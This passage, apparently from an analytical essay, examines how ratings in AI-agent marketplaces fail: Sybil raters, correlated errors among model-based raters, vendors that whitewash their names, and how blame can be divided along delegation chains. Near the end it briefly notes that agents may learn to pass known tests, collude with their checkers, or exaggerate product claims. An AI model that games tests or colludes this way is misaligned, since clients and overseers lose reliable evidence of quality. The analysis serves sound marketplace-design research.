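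A marketplace could look for payments that return to the buyer, and weight each rating by the fees the rater's owner has paid across many unrelated vendors. An attacker can fake this payment history too, but doing so costs more. Buyers also shouldn't decide how much to pay based on a score alone because, as *AgentValve* notes, the score doesn't limit how much they could lose.

Later counts suggest that the registries have grown much faster than their usefulness to buyers. On Ethereum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of agents had no client ratings by 9 June 2026. Of the 1,652 agents that clients had rated, 89% had only one rater. At the start of December, Aspern, a company that sells data on AI agents and blockchain investments, counted 911,582 ratings across the networks it follows. Ten addresses had written 34% of them, and 92% of the 236,802 rated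 agents had only one rater.

Some of those ten addresses may be honest monitoring services that automatically check whether agents respond. Their ratings could help a buyer avoid an agent that is offline, but they don't come from customers. Removing Sybils also doesn't add a second opinion on a vendor that has only one rater.

### Liars and colluders in Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) tests a more careful scoring rule against dishonest raters. Its system, Cairn, lets agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn uses a version of the Beta model in which ratings lose half their weight every three days. When there is little recent evidence, it also pulls the score towards 0.5, so one bad rating of a new agent lowers its score only from 0.5 to about 0.46.

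In the simulations, agents hired one another, received a right or wrong answer, and left a rating. Some agents always answered wrongly, and others answered correctly for a while and then began to fail. Some rated every other agent zero, and others formed groups whose members praised each other and rated outsiders zero.

Cairn did well while most raters were honest. For agents that were right only some of the time but rated truthfully, the final score differed from the true success rate by an average of 0.017. Cairn caught 95% of the agents that turned bad within the simulated period. But once slanderers made up about half of the population, it wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents, and its detection of colluding groups collapsed similarly. If the Sybil flags on Base are even roughly right, the share of honest ratings there is far below what Cairn needs.

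How well the system detected liars also depended on how agents chose whom to hire. Chard and colleagues measured detection with an F1 score, which is 1 if the system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. It was 1.00 when agents hired at random and 0.94 when they favoured higher scores but sometimes hired lower-scoring agents. When they hired only agents above a fixed score, it fell to 0.07, because nobody used the suspected liars often enough to build up evidence against them. The strict rule may still have protected buyers, who mostly want to avoid hiring liars, whether or not the system identifies them. A marketplace that wants reliable scores could send a few harmless test jobs to low-scoring vendors.

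Cairn suits tools that change from week to week better than it suits contracts. If the shop owner's assistant reported the liability clause after eight months, the report would count fully that day but only about a thousandth as much a month later. The simulated honest raters also knew at once whether an answer was right, so the simulation included nothing like a mistranslated clause that every honest rater approves.

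### What a thousand honest raters are worth

A rating is *authentic* if it comes from a real customer who reports what they found. It is *independent* if its error isn't correlated with the errors of the other ratings. A thousand shop owners may each have an AI assistant that buys a translation and honestly rates it. If all the assistants run on one model that misreads the same legal phrase, their ratings are authentic but not independent.

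Suppose each of *n* ratings has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of κ. The variance of the average error is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\kappa\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\kappa\bigr].$$

The average error of *n*<sub>eff</sub> independent raters has a variance of σ²/*n*<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that would be just as accurate:

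$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\kappa}.$$

With *n* = 1,000 and κ = 0.3, this is 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3. Adding more raters hardly helps, because the figure cannot exceed 1/κ.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 raters | Worth of 1,000 raters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

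Even a correlation of 0.01, which a marketplace could easily overlook, reduces a thousand raters to 91.

A correlation between raters is hard to interpret because they may agree for a good reason. In a separate test, Chard and colleagues had two models from different companies, Gemma and Claude Sonnet, score 3,306 comments by AI agents on a social network. Their scores correlated at 0.85, but that figure alone doesn't show whether both models recognised good comments or both liked the same empty style.

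A marketplace therefore needs work of known quality, such as the old translations that lawyers have checked. Suppose two assistants each miss the serious error in 20% of the faulty translations. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss it in 4%. If they actually both miss it in 10%, the correlation between their mistakes is

$$\frac{0.10-0.04}{0.2\times0.8}=0.375.$$

By the formula, any number of such assistants would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

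Copies of one model, such as the Qwen3 judges, vote almost alike, but different models also tend to share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure comes from questions with fixed answers, so it can't go straight into the formula for translations, but it is a reason not to assume that different models err independently.

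Using several models helps up to a point. Suppose a marketplace has thousands of raters divided equally among five models, with an error correlation of 0.9 within each model and 0.3 between models. The average correlation is 0.9/5 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.42, so all the raters together are worth about 2.4 independent ones, compared with 1.1 if they all used the same model. A score could show how many ratings came from each model. The shop owner might learn more from one lawyer's rating than from the ratings of another thousand assistants.

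The same arithmetic applies to people who read each other's reviews or follow the same advice, though people rarely share a blind spot as exactly as copies of a program do. Shared errors don't show up in how the raters' wallets were funded, so a search for Sybils won't find them.

### Vendors that start again under a new name

Identities that are easy to create help dishonest vendors as well as dishonest raters. A textbook published by eCampusOntario describes the usual trick. A seller earns an excellent reputation on many small deals, takes the money from one huge deal, and then returns under a new name, a step called *whitewashing*.

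*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) explains why honest newcomers are hurt when anyone can replace a bad name for free. Any newcomer might have cheated under an earlier name, so buyers have to be suspicious of them all.

An entry fee can stop whitewashing, but it has the same side effect. In the game Loiseau uses, two honest traders earn 1 each per round, and a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2. Cheating therefore brings an extra 1 now, but the cheater must pay the fee *f* to return in the next round. If a payment next round counts δ times as much as one today, the fee deters cheating when δ*f* is at least 1. With δ = 0.9, the fee must be at least 1.11, which is more than an honest newcomer earns in the first round.

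Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, examine when an AI vendor gains by cashing in its reputation. In a simplified form, it gains when

$$G>(V_{\text{old}}-V_{\text{new}})+C+D.$$

*G* is what the vendor can take at once. *V*<sub>old</sub> is the future profit it can expect with its present reputation, and *V*<sub>new</sub> is the future profit it can expect after starting again. *C* is the direct cost of returning to business, and *D* is any deposit it would lose.

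For example, a translation vendor might make a profit of €600 a month under its established name. Under a new name, it would make €200 a month for six months and then €600 again. Starting over would cost it €2,400 in lost profit, plus perhaps €10 for the new account. If there is no deposit and we ignore the delay in receiving profits, the owner gains by disappearing with customers' advance payments once those payments exceed €2,410.

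Fake ratings lower this threshold. If the owner can buy enough of them to rebuild the reputation in one month, the lost profit is only €400, and advance payments of more than €410 are worth taking. Making ratings harder to fake therefore also gives established vendors more reason to stay honest.

A good reputation can increase a vendor's temptation to cheat, because it attracts more and larger orders, and so more money that the vendor could take without doing the work. The vendor with the highest score therefore isn't necessarily the safest to pay in advance. Gatta and colleagues also point out that a larger deposit discourages cheating but makes honest work more expensive. Their paper presents a theoretical model, so it identifies the conditions for cheating but doesn't measure how often AI vendors cheat.

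The shop owner's problem can also arise without a theft. Suppose an agent's owner takes on contracts at a steady rate, opens a new account every 180 days and abandons the old one. If hidden faults surface at a constant rate, on average 240 days after each contract, only about 30% of those that ever surface do so while the responsible account is still in use. The rest don't affect the rating of the account the owner is now using. A marketplace could prevent this by tying each account to a verified owner and carrying the owner's record over to new accounts.

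### Fake-review law and ratings by agents

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from creating or selling consumer reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was like. The rule also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and it covers star ratings without text. Ratings from the translation agent's 200 invented customers would clearly fall under the ban if the marketplace presented those customers as consumers.

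It is less clear whether the rule covers an honest rating that an assistant leaves after a real purchase. The rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation written by a consumer or a supposed consumer. A court might treat the assistant as a tool its owner used to write the review, or might decide that a rating openly labelled as an agent's falls outside the definition. A marketplace that presented the rating as a person's opinion would risk misleading buyers about who wrote it. The commission can also act against deceptive business practices under its general powers.

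In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake consumer reviews since April 2025, meaning reviews that claim to reflect a person's genuine experience but don't. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The shop owner may not have opened the translation she bought when her assistant gave it five stars. If the marketplace showed that rating as her own experience, it could be misleading even though the purchase was real. A label such as "rated automatically on delivery" would reduce the risk.

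European Union rules that have applied since May 2022 ban traders from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews. They also ban sites from claiming that reviews come from consumers who bought or used the product unless the sites take reasonable steps to check. EU law defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade or business. If a shop owner has a supplier contract translated and her AI assistant rates the work, a marketplace would be wrong to say that the rating came from a consumer, because the assistant isn't a natural person and the owner is acting for her business.

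The British rules also mainly protect individuals acting outside their business. Ratings on a marketplace where companies' agents hire each other may therefore fall largely outside the UK and EU rules on consumer reviews, although general laws against fraud and misleading advertising can still apply. None of the three sets of rules requires raters to be independent, so a thousand assistants could honestly approve the same mistranslated clause without breaking them.

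## Divide credit and blame among the vendors in a chain

Even real, independent raters usually rate only the vendor they hired. Suppose the shop owner tells her assistant about the €9,000 loss, and the assistant lowers its rating of the translation agent from five stars to one. The terminology agent, which got the clause wrong, still has no rating from this job. Other translation agents will keep hiring it, perhaps including the shop owner's next translator.

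The single star also puts the whole loss on one vendor, when at least four things contributed to it. The terminology agent made the error. The translation agent chose that supplier and passed on its work unchecked. The assistant asked for a translated file and, let us say, did not mention in its brief that the shop owner was about to sign the contract. Bad luck also contributed, because the clause would have cost nothing without a dispute.

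Luck is the easiest of these contributions to remove. If one in ten such errors leads to a €9,000 dispute, nine vendors who make the error keep clean records and the tenth takes all the blame. A marketplace could count every such error at its expected cost of €900. It would first have to find the errors that caused no dispute, for example by asking lawyers to check a random sample of old contracts. The other contributions are harder to separate because the result depends on how they combine.

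### Why sharing a result weakens incentives

Suppose the two vendors split the value of the finished translation equally. Each can run an extra legal check that costs it €6 and adds €10 to that value. A vendor would receive only €5 of what its own check adds, so neither runs one, even though both checks together would add €20 for €12.

Changing how the two vendors split the translation's value won't get both to run their checks. For that, each must lose at least €6 in pay if it alone skips. The client sees only that the translation is worth €10 less and can't tell which vendor skipped, so both must lose at least €6, or €12 in total. If the vendors always share the full value, their combined pay falls by only €10.

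Holmström (1982) proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border (2004) sets out the assumptions in lecture notes of the same title, which fill gaps in the proof. A team has at least two members, each of whom cares only about their own pay minus the cost of their effort. More effort from any member raises the team's output, though by less and less, and the best plan needs some effort from everyone. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so pay can depend only on total output, and the members share all of that output. Under these conditions, no sharing rule can make every member want to follow the best plan.

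For rules without sudden jumps, the proof is short. Let *x* be the team's output, *a*<sub>i</sub> a member's effort, *v*<sub>i</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub>) its cost and *s*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) the member's pay. The best plan and the member's own choice require, respectively,

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i}=v_i'(a_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i}=v_i'(a_i).$$

Both can hold only if *s*<sub>i</sub>′(*x*) = 1, meaning each member receives the whole of any extra euro the team produces. But if the members share exactly *x*, their shares of an extra euro add up to one, so they can't each receive all of it. Border's full proof also covers rules with jumps, by the same reasoning as in the €12 and €10 example.

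The theorem assumes that members can adjust their effort smoothly. If each check were all or nothing and cost €4, an equal split would be enough, because each vendor's €5 would cover it. With smooth effort, under the best plan each vendor works until the last minute costs as much as it adds, so any share below 100% is too small to cover that minute.

One possible solution is for the client to stop sharing out all the money and pay each vendor a €7 bonus only if the translation reaches its full value. A vendor that expects the other to check then gains €1 by checking too. Holmström saw this as a new role for the principal, as the outsider who withholds money when the team falls short. In this example, though, both vendors skip the check if each expects the other to skip it. The client also does better when exactly one vendor skips, because it gains €10 of extra value and pays no bonus, instead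 of gaining €20 and paying €14. It therefore has a reason to claim that the work fell short.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the result changes when members dislike risk. A contract that punishes all but one member after a bad outcome can then sometimes produce the best plan, even though the team keeps all the money. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) mentions that working together repeatedly can also help, because members can reward each other for effort over time.

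Reputation is easier to use than money in one respect, because ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. A marketplace can give both vendors one star for the same contract, so that each bears most of the consequences of its own carelessness. But a careful vendor's score also falls when its partner is careless. Over many jobs with different partners, these effects tend to average out. If two vendors always work together, no number of joint ratings can show which one is better.

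### Splitting a result with the Shapley value

The usual formula for dividing a joint result is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each member's share is the amount they add when members join the team one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose the translation agent alone would produce a translation worth 40, the terminology agent alone would produce a glossary worth 10, and together they produce work worth 100.

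| Order of joining | Translation agent adds | Terminology agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation agent first | 40 | 60 |
| Terminology agent first | 90 | 10 |
| Average | 65 | 35 |

Put another way, each vendor keeps what it could produce alone, and they split the extra 50 from working together equally. For *n* members, where *v*(*C*) is what a group *C* would produce, member *i* receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr].$$

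According to *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Members who contribute equally to every group receive equal shares. A member who adds nothing to any group receives nothing. A member's shares from two separate jobs add up to its share from the two jobs combined.

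That paper also subtracts each agent's cost from its share, so an expensive agent does not receive full credit for quality alone. If the terminology agent charged 20, its share would fall from 35 to 15.

A simpler method credits each member with the amount the team would lose without it. Without the translation agent the result falls by 90, and without the terminology agent it falls by 60. These credits add up to 150, but there is only 100 to share. Holmström's theorem centres on the same conflict between crediting each member for its full effect on the result and sharing out no more than the total.

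The assistant's brief can also count as a member. Suppose the two vendors together produce 100 with a clear brief but only 70 with a vague one, and the brief makes no difference to either vendor working alone. The shares are then 60 for the translation agent, 30 for the terminology agent and 10 for the brief. When the brief is clear, a rating that ignores it gives each vendor 5 too much.

Blame can be divided in the same way. Suppose a correct clause, a check by the translation agent, and a brief that asked for a legal review would each have prevented the €9,000 loss on its own. The Shapley value then assigns €3,000 of the loss to each of the three parties. A vendor can also have a negative share of the credit, which means that its work made the result worse (*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, 2025).

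*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by how much of the decision each agent passes on. If the assistant delegates 90% of the decision and the translation agent passes on 60% of what it receives, the assistant bears 10% of the responsibility, the translation agent 36% and the terminology agent 54%. The paper says the vendors' shares add up to one, but this is true only if the assistant delegates everything. The bigger problem is that the terminology agent would bear 54% of the blame even if it had translated the clause correctly.

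### What a marketplace would need to know

The figures 40, 10 and 100 are made up. In practice, a marketplace has only the finished translation and must estimate what each vendor would have produced alone. The number of possible groups doubles with each added member. *HiveMind* (2025) counts 128 for a team of seven agents and reduces this to 49 by leaving out groups that could not have done the job.

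Developers who control every agent can rerun a job without one of them. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* describes replaying the original record up to the missing agent's first turn, then letting the others continue from there. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that these reruns are expensive and unstable, because removing one message changes everything that later agents read and write.

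Their alternative needs only one run. A language model traces each part of the final answer back to the agents whose work supported it, and a formula divides the credit. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer calls to the model than testing every group of agents, and ranked the agents in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.81). But Jiang and colleagues found that an agent that contributes little can still do great damage when it fails. The terminology agent may have supplied only twenty words of a forty-page contract, so a score based on its contribution would hardly reflect the error.

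A marketplace usually can't use either method. It doesn't control the vendors, so it can't order reruns, and it would have to wait months to learn how the alternative translations turned out. It also may not know that the terminology agent took part.

If vendors recorded their suppliers, a marketplace could use ordinary contracts to estimate roughly how each supplier affects losses. Different translation agents would use different terminology agents, and some might switch. The marketplace could compare the later losses from work done before and after many such switches. It would have to allow for vendors that hire specialists only for their hardest contracts.

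### How well AI systems find the cause of a failure

An AI system can use the full record of a failed job to look for the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and the step (a message or action) responsible for each failure. If several mistakes were each enough to cause the failure, they chose the earliest one whose correction would have led to success.

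Among the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, the best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. Models have improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, when simply asked to find the mistake, named the right agent in 67% of failures from automatically assembled teams and 82% of failures from a team that people had designed. It named the right step in 51% and 36%, respectively.

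The most accurate methods trace how information moved between agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one failure, a web-browsing agent retrieved a correct film ranking, a second agent missed a film in it, and a later step reported the wrong count. The method traced the error to the second agent, as the human experts had.

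| Benchmark | Year of method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, first methods | 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, dependency map | 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, dependency map | 2026 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, candidates compared with instructions | 2026 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Scores on Who&When Pro are high partly because its designers inserted the errors deliberately, and simple prompting already finds about 70% of the faulty steps. The failures in LongRCA Bench arose naturally in jobs that average 156 steps, and half of them continued for at least 48 steps after the mistake. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that always naming the most common culprit for each type of job would have been right 40.3% of the time, so 51.1% is a modest improvement. A newer method in *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also found the exact step in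 only about 24% of these long failures, though at much lower cost.

Blame in a chain of vendors should depend on whether an agent introduced an error or inherited it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks this at each handoff. In its example, one agent correctly calculates that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, and the next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Across five sets of failures, some with inserted errors, the method averaged 66.8% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 57.6% in identifying the step, without seeing the right answer. Running it on all 1,228 cases cost about $1.90, so price is unlikely to stop a marketplace from trying it.

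#### Using an imperfect diagnosis

A system that names the right vendor 72% of the time can be good enough for a score and still too unreliable for deciding who pays compensation. Suppose two vendors always work together, and the first causes 80 of every 100 failures. If the diagnosis errs at random, the first vendor gets the blame in

$$80\times0.72+20\times0.28\approx63$$

cases and the second in 37. The difference shrinks, but the ranking is right, and more failures make it more certain. In a single €9,000 case, there is a 28% chance of charging the wrong vendor. More cases don't help the score either if the system tends to blame whichever vendor is most visible.

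Marketplaces will usually have worse evidence than the researchers did. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a system could diagnose failures with the agents' outputs but not the instructions and other inputs they received. Accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step where the failure occurred. The paper also estimates that developers can't reliably diagnose at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. In the contract case, a marketplace might have only the finished file, and it would have to keep even that for eight months.

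These tests also start from a failure that somebody has already noticed, and people often disagree about its cause. In LongRCA Bench, two annotators who studied the same failure named the same culprit only 66.1% of the time. Some disagreement reflects the choice of rule, as the shop owner's contract illustrates:

| Rule | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|
| Who&When: the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the job | The terminology agent, if the brief was adequate |
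| *Seeing the Whole Elephant*: the agent that missed an error it was responsible for catching | The translation agent, if checking was part of its job |
| LongRCA Bench: the instruction, if it already contained the error | The assistant, if its brief named the wrong country's law |

A marketplace should therefore publish its rule before it assigns blame. Blaming vendors for errors they should have caught also encourages checking, because the translation agent has little reason to look for errors if the marketplace blames only the vendor that made them.

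*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as errors by individual models, and that a badly specified plan can do more damage than no plan at all. A rating form that covers only the vendor gives an assistant no place to record a mistake in its own brief.

### What is lost at each hop

Errors add up along a chain even when every vendor is fairly good. Mittal gives the example of a contract review that passes through three agents, each right 85% of the time. If all three must be right and their errors are independent, the final answer is correct only about 61% of the time (0.85³).

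Ratings become less informative in a similar way. Suppose the terminology agent buys definitions from a legal dictionary agent and rates it. Suppose also that the shop owner's outcome correlates at 0.7 with her assistant's assessment, the assistant's assessment at 0.7 with the translation agent's, and the translation agent's at 0.7 with the terminology agent's. If each rater learns about the outcome only through the rater one step closer to the shop owner, and their errors are independent, the correlations multiply, and the terminology agent's assessment correlates at about 0.34 with her outcome.

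| Hops from the outcome | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.17 |

The dictionary agent's rating therefore correlates at about 0.34 with the shop owner's outcome, even though each rater in the chain largely agrees with the next. By the same estimate as before, a buyer who chose the top-rated of ten dictionary agents would improve the outcome by about half a standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.7, the improvement would be more than one standard deviation.

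This calculation can be too pessimistic. The translation agent may judge legal terms better than the assistant can, so its assessment could be closer to the outcome than the multiplication suggests. But close agreement between neighbours doesn't prove that their assessments are accurate. If the assistant's assessment correlates with the outcome at only 0.3, and each later assessment correlates with the one before it at 0.95 because they all reward tidy formatting, the correlation after three hops is 0.27. The shop owner could avoid the intermediate steps by reporting directly to each vendor, if she knew who the vendors were.

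### Whether vendors will check their own suppliers

There is a good argument that the shop owner needs only one accurate score, for the vendor she hires. She cares whether the contract is right, whoever worked on it. If the translation agent's score falls every time a supplier does a bad job, the agent's owner has a reason to choose suppliers carefully. The agent's owner also buys far more terminology work than any shop owner does, and can compare suppliers and drop the bad ones.

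The argument is sound when failures reach that vendor's record. Suppose careful screening costs the translation agent's owner €2 per contract and reduces serious supplier errors from 5% to 1%. If each recorded error costs the owner €300 in lost business, screening saves €12 per contract when every error is recorded, and it pays for itself when more than a sixth are. With the delays assumed earlier for contracts, a 180-day rating window records 53% of errors, which makes screening worthwhile, but a 14-day window records only 6%, which is too few.

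The owner must also be able to recognise a good supplier. The translation agent probably hired a specialist because it couldn't judge legal terms itself, and it may be no better than the assistant at checking the specialist's work. A bad record also does little to deter an owner who can easily start again under a new name, a problem that Gatta and colleagues model.

Screening can also fail because of *collective reputation*, a reputation that several vendors share because buyers can't tell them apart. Ten translation agents might sell under one brand with one score. If an error costs all ten equally, each agent's owner bears only a tenth of the loss, so screening saves that owner €1.20 but costs €2. Nobody screens, although the group would gain €10 per contract from it. This is the free-riding in Holmström's theorem, except that the vendors share a score instead of pay.

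Hidden suppliers cause a different problem, because their errors are spread across many vendors. For example, a terminology agent might work for 40 translation agents, each of which sends it 50 contracts a year. If it makes a serious error in one contract out of 200, about ten clients a year suffer, but 78% of the translation agents see no error at all, even if every error comes to light within the year. Each of the others is likely to treat its one bad case as an accident. A public record for the supplier would reveal the pattern. A buyer who hires two translation agents for safety could also see from it that both depend on the same supplier.

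*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments and disputes between agents, would make the choice of supplier part of a vendor's record. In its example, a company's agent hires a broker to source goods, and the broker hires a carrier to handle the booking. The carrier reserves a port slot at a fee above the company's limit and can't cancel it. The broker's record would then reflect whom it hired, on what terms and with what safeguards, as well as its own work. This would give vendors a reason to screen suppliers without requiring the client to rate those suppliers.

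### What *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets out a fuller system for such chains, in which each vendor is liable to whoever hired it. The shop owner's side holds the translation agent responsible for everything it delivers, even when the terminology agent caused the fault. The translation agent then seeks compensation from the terminology agent.

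Checking works in the same order. The assistant may have no contract with the terminology agent, and the translation agent may not want to reveal its supplier. The translation agent therefore checks the terminology and sends a signed report with its own work, and the assistant checks whether the translation agent checks well. This matches how real supply chains work, but the vendor that writes the report wants to be paid. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having an independent body certify the vendor's checking.

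In long chains, responsibility can still be spread too thinly to assign. The paper proposes *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. For the contract, the translation agent could guarantee the legal terms itself, or ask the shop owner before handing them to a specialist. A guarantee is useful only if the vendor can pay, so the paper would also require vendors to deposit money before they start, to cover disputes raised within a set period. An error that emerges later would still change the vendor's reputation score, so the shop owner's loss would have gone on the translation agent's record after eight months.

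Tomašev and colleagues recognise that vendors can protect a score by taking only easy work. Suppose vendor X accepts only simple contracts and gets 97% of them right. Vendor Y takes equal numbers of simple and difficult contracts, and gets 99% of the simple ones and 90% of the difficult ones right. Y's overall score is 94.5%, so X ranks higher even though Y is better at simple contracts. Tomašev and colleagues would replace the single score with separate signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. This helps if someone other than the vendor decides which contracts count as difficult. Otherwise, a vendor in a chain could keep the easy clauses for its own record and pass the hard ones to a supplier.

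Vendors can also be blamed for someone else's instructions. The paper warns that a trustworthy agent could lose reputation for carrying out a malicious request. It recommends that agents examine requests, ask for clarification and refuse where necessary, and that market audits separate bad execution from malicious instructions. The same approach would suit careless instructions. If the translation agent had asked which country's law governed the contract and the assistant had answered wrongly, a saved copy of that exchange would shift much of the blame to the assistant.

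The proposal includes no experiments, and much of it depends on records that vendors have reasons to withhold. But the permanent record it requires of who delegated what to whom would help with most of the methods above. For each job, a marketplace could start by storing the brief, a list of the suppliers, and a note of who checked which part. It could keep the list sealed until a client reports a loss, so that vendors don't have to reveal their suppliers to competitors. When the shop owner reported the clause, the marketplace could open the list, find the terminology agent, and look for the same error in other contracts that agent had worked on.

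## Bring the principal's outcomes into the score

A marketplace can trace a faulty clause to other contracts only after the shop owner has reported her loss. For scores to track principals' outcomes, the marketplace must learn what those outcomes are. It can ask principals, pay experts to check a sample of jobs, or rely on complaints. It can also make ratings harder to fake and limit the damage from a wrong score. Some of these remedies need little more than a question or an extra field in a record, while others require deposits or block honest trade.

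### Ratings that the principal confirms

The assistant's rating could stay provisional until the principal confirms or changes it. For the contract, the shop owner could do this after a year by answering a question about losses. Her answer would reflect her own aim instead of the assistant's, but would still miss a faulty clause that had not yet caused a dispute.

Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, tested a similar idea in a simulated market. A shopper's AI agent asks competing platforms for a product, and each returns one product with an explanation. The agent ranks the offers and the shopper decides whether to buy. A third of the platforms exaggerated by praising their products selectively, but they did not invent features.

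When the agent kept no record of past purchases, the exaggerators took first place in 73–78% of rankings. When it recorded whether each platform's claims matched the shopper's review after the purchase, their share fell to 36–41%, close to the third they would get by chance. Shoppers were also more likely to buy the product that the real customer behind each case had rated highly.

A language model wrote the reviews after purchase, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably real shoppers would report. Each agent also learned only from its own user. That could work for someone who shops every week, but the shop owner signs only one or two contracts a year and needs an agent that learns from other people's outcomes.

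The marketplace doesn't have to ask about every job. It can question a random sample of principals and use their answers to correct the assistants' ratings:

$$\text{corrected score}=\bar a_{\text{all}}+(\bar y_{\text{sample}}-\bar a_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here *a* is the share of jobs that assistants approved and *y* is the share that turned out well for the principal. For example, assistants might approve 98% of a vendor's 1,000 jobs. In a sample of 100 of those jobs, they might approve 97 when only 90 turned out well. The corrected score would then be 98% + (90% − 97%) = 91%. If the assistants' ratings are unrelated to outcomes, they only add noise, and the marketplace should score the vendor on the principals' outcomes alone, which gives 90%.

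A confirmation is worth little if the assistant clicks the button for its owner. Vendors may also offer refunds in return for a good answer. So the marketplace should choose which owners to ask, contact them directly, and treat silence as a missing answer rather than as approval.

### Proof of payment and task

A rating linked to a payment and a task is harder to fake. The link to a task also lets the marketplace match a loss reported eight months later to the right job and vendor. Xiong and colleagues found that almost no ERC-8004 records have either link.

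Proof of payment alone doesn't stop a vendor's owner from paying the vendor through a second account. *Anduin* makes such payments less useful by starting each buyer's ranking from the vendors that buyer already pays. If the shop owner already uses a bookkeeping agent, a translation agent rises in her ranking when the bookkeeper's other customers also pay for its translations. To fake such a customer, an attacker has to spend real money at a bookkeeper they don't control.

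*Anduin* tested this on records of 66 million payments worth $6.1 million. Manipulating the ranking cost an attacker about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under a common method that counts shared customers. The top-ranked vendor was also the one the buyer hired next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when vendors were ranked by their number of customers.

This is good evidence that payment records can resist manipulation by fake customers and predict whom a buyer will hire, but not that the buyer will be happy with the result.

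### Separate scores by task and strength of checking

*AgentReputation* would also record how someone checked each job. A scan of a program's code would count for less than automatic tests, which would count for less than a review by an expert who tries to break the program. The score for each kind of work would give more weight to stronger and more recent checks.

In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, and automatic scanners have checked ten of its security audits. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging jobs, plus 30 security audits with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. A client needs an audit of a program that controls $10 million. A single score would probably favour the first agent. *AgentReputation* leaves out the debugging jobs and ranks the second agent higher, because it has more audits and they were checked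 more rigorously.

This would keep price look-ups out of a vendor's score for legal translation and show whether a good score came from a lawyer's review or only from a check that the file opened. However, the paper includes no experiment and does not specify how to measure the strength of a check.

Separate scores also leave less data for each kind of work. If a vendor has 100 ratings spread evenly over ten kinds, each score uses only ten ratings. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, as assumed earlier, the reliability of the score falls from 0.96 to 0.71. The separate score still predicts the outcome better if the ceiling on its correlation with the outcome is at least 16% higher than the combined score's. A rise from 0.30 to 0.35 would be just enough.

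Agents may learn to pass well-known tests without becoming good at the work, and may collude with the people or agents who check them. *AgentReputation* suggests creating new tests as needed and assigning checkers at random.

### Random checks of factory auditors in India

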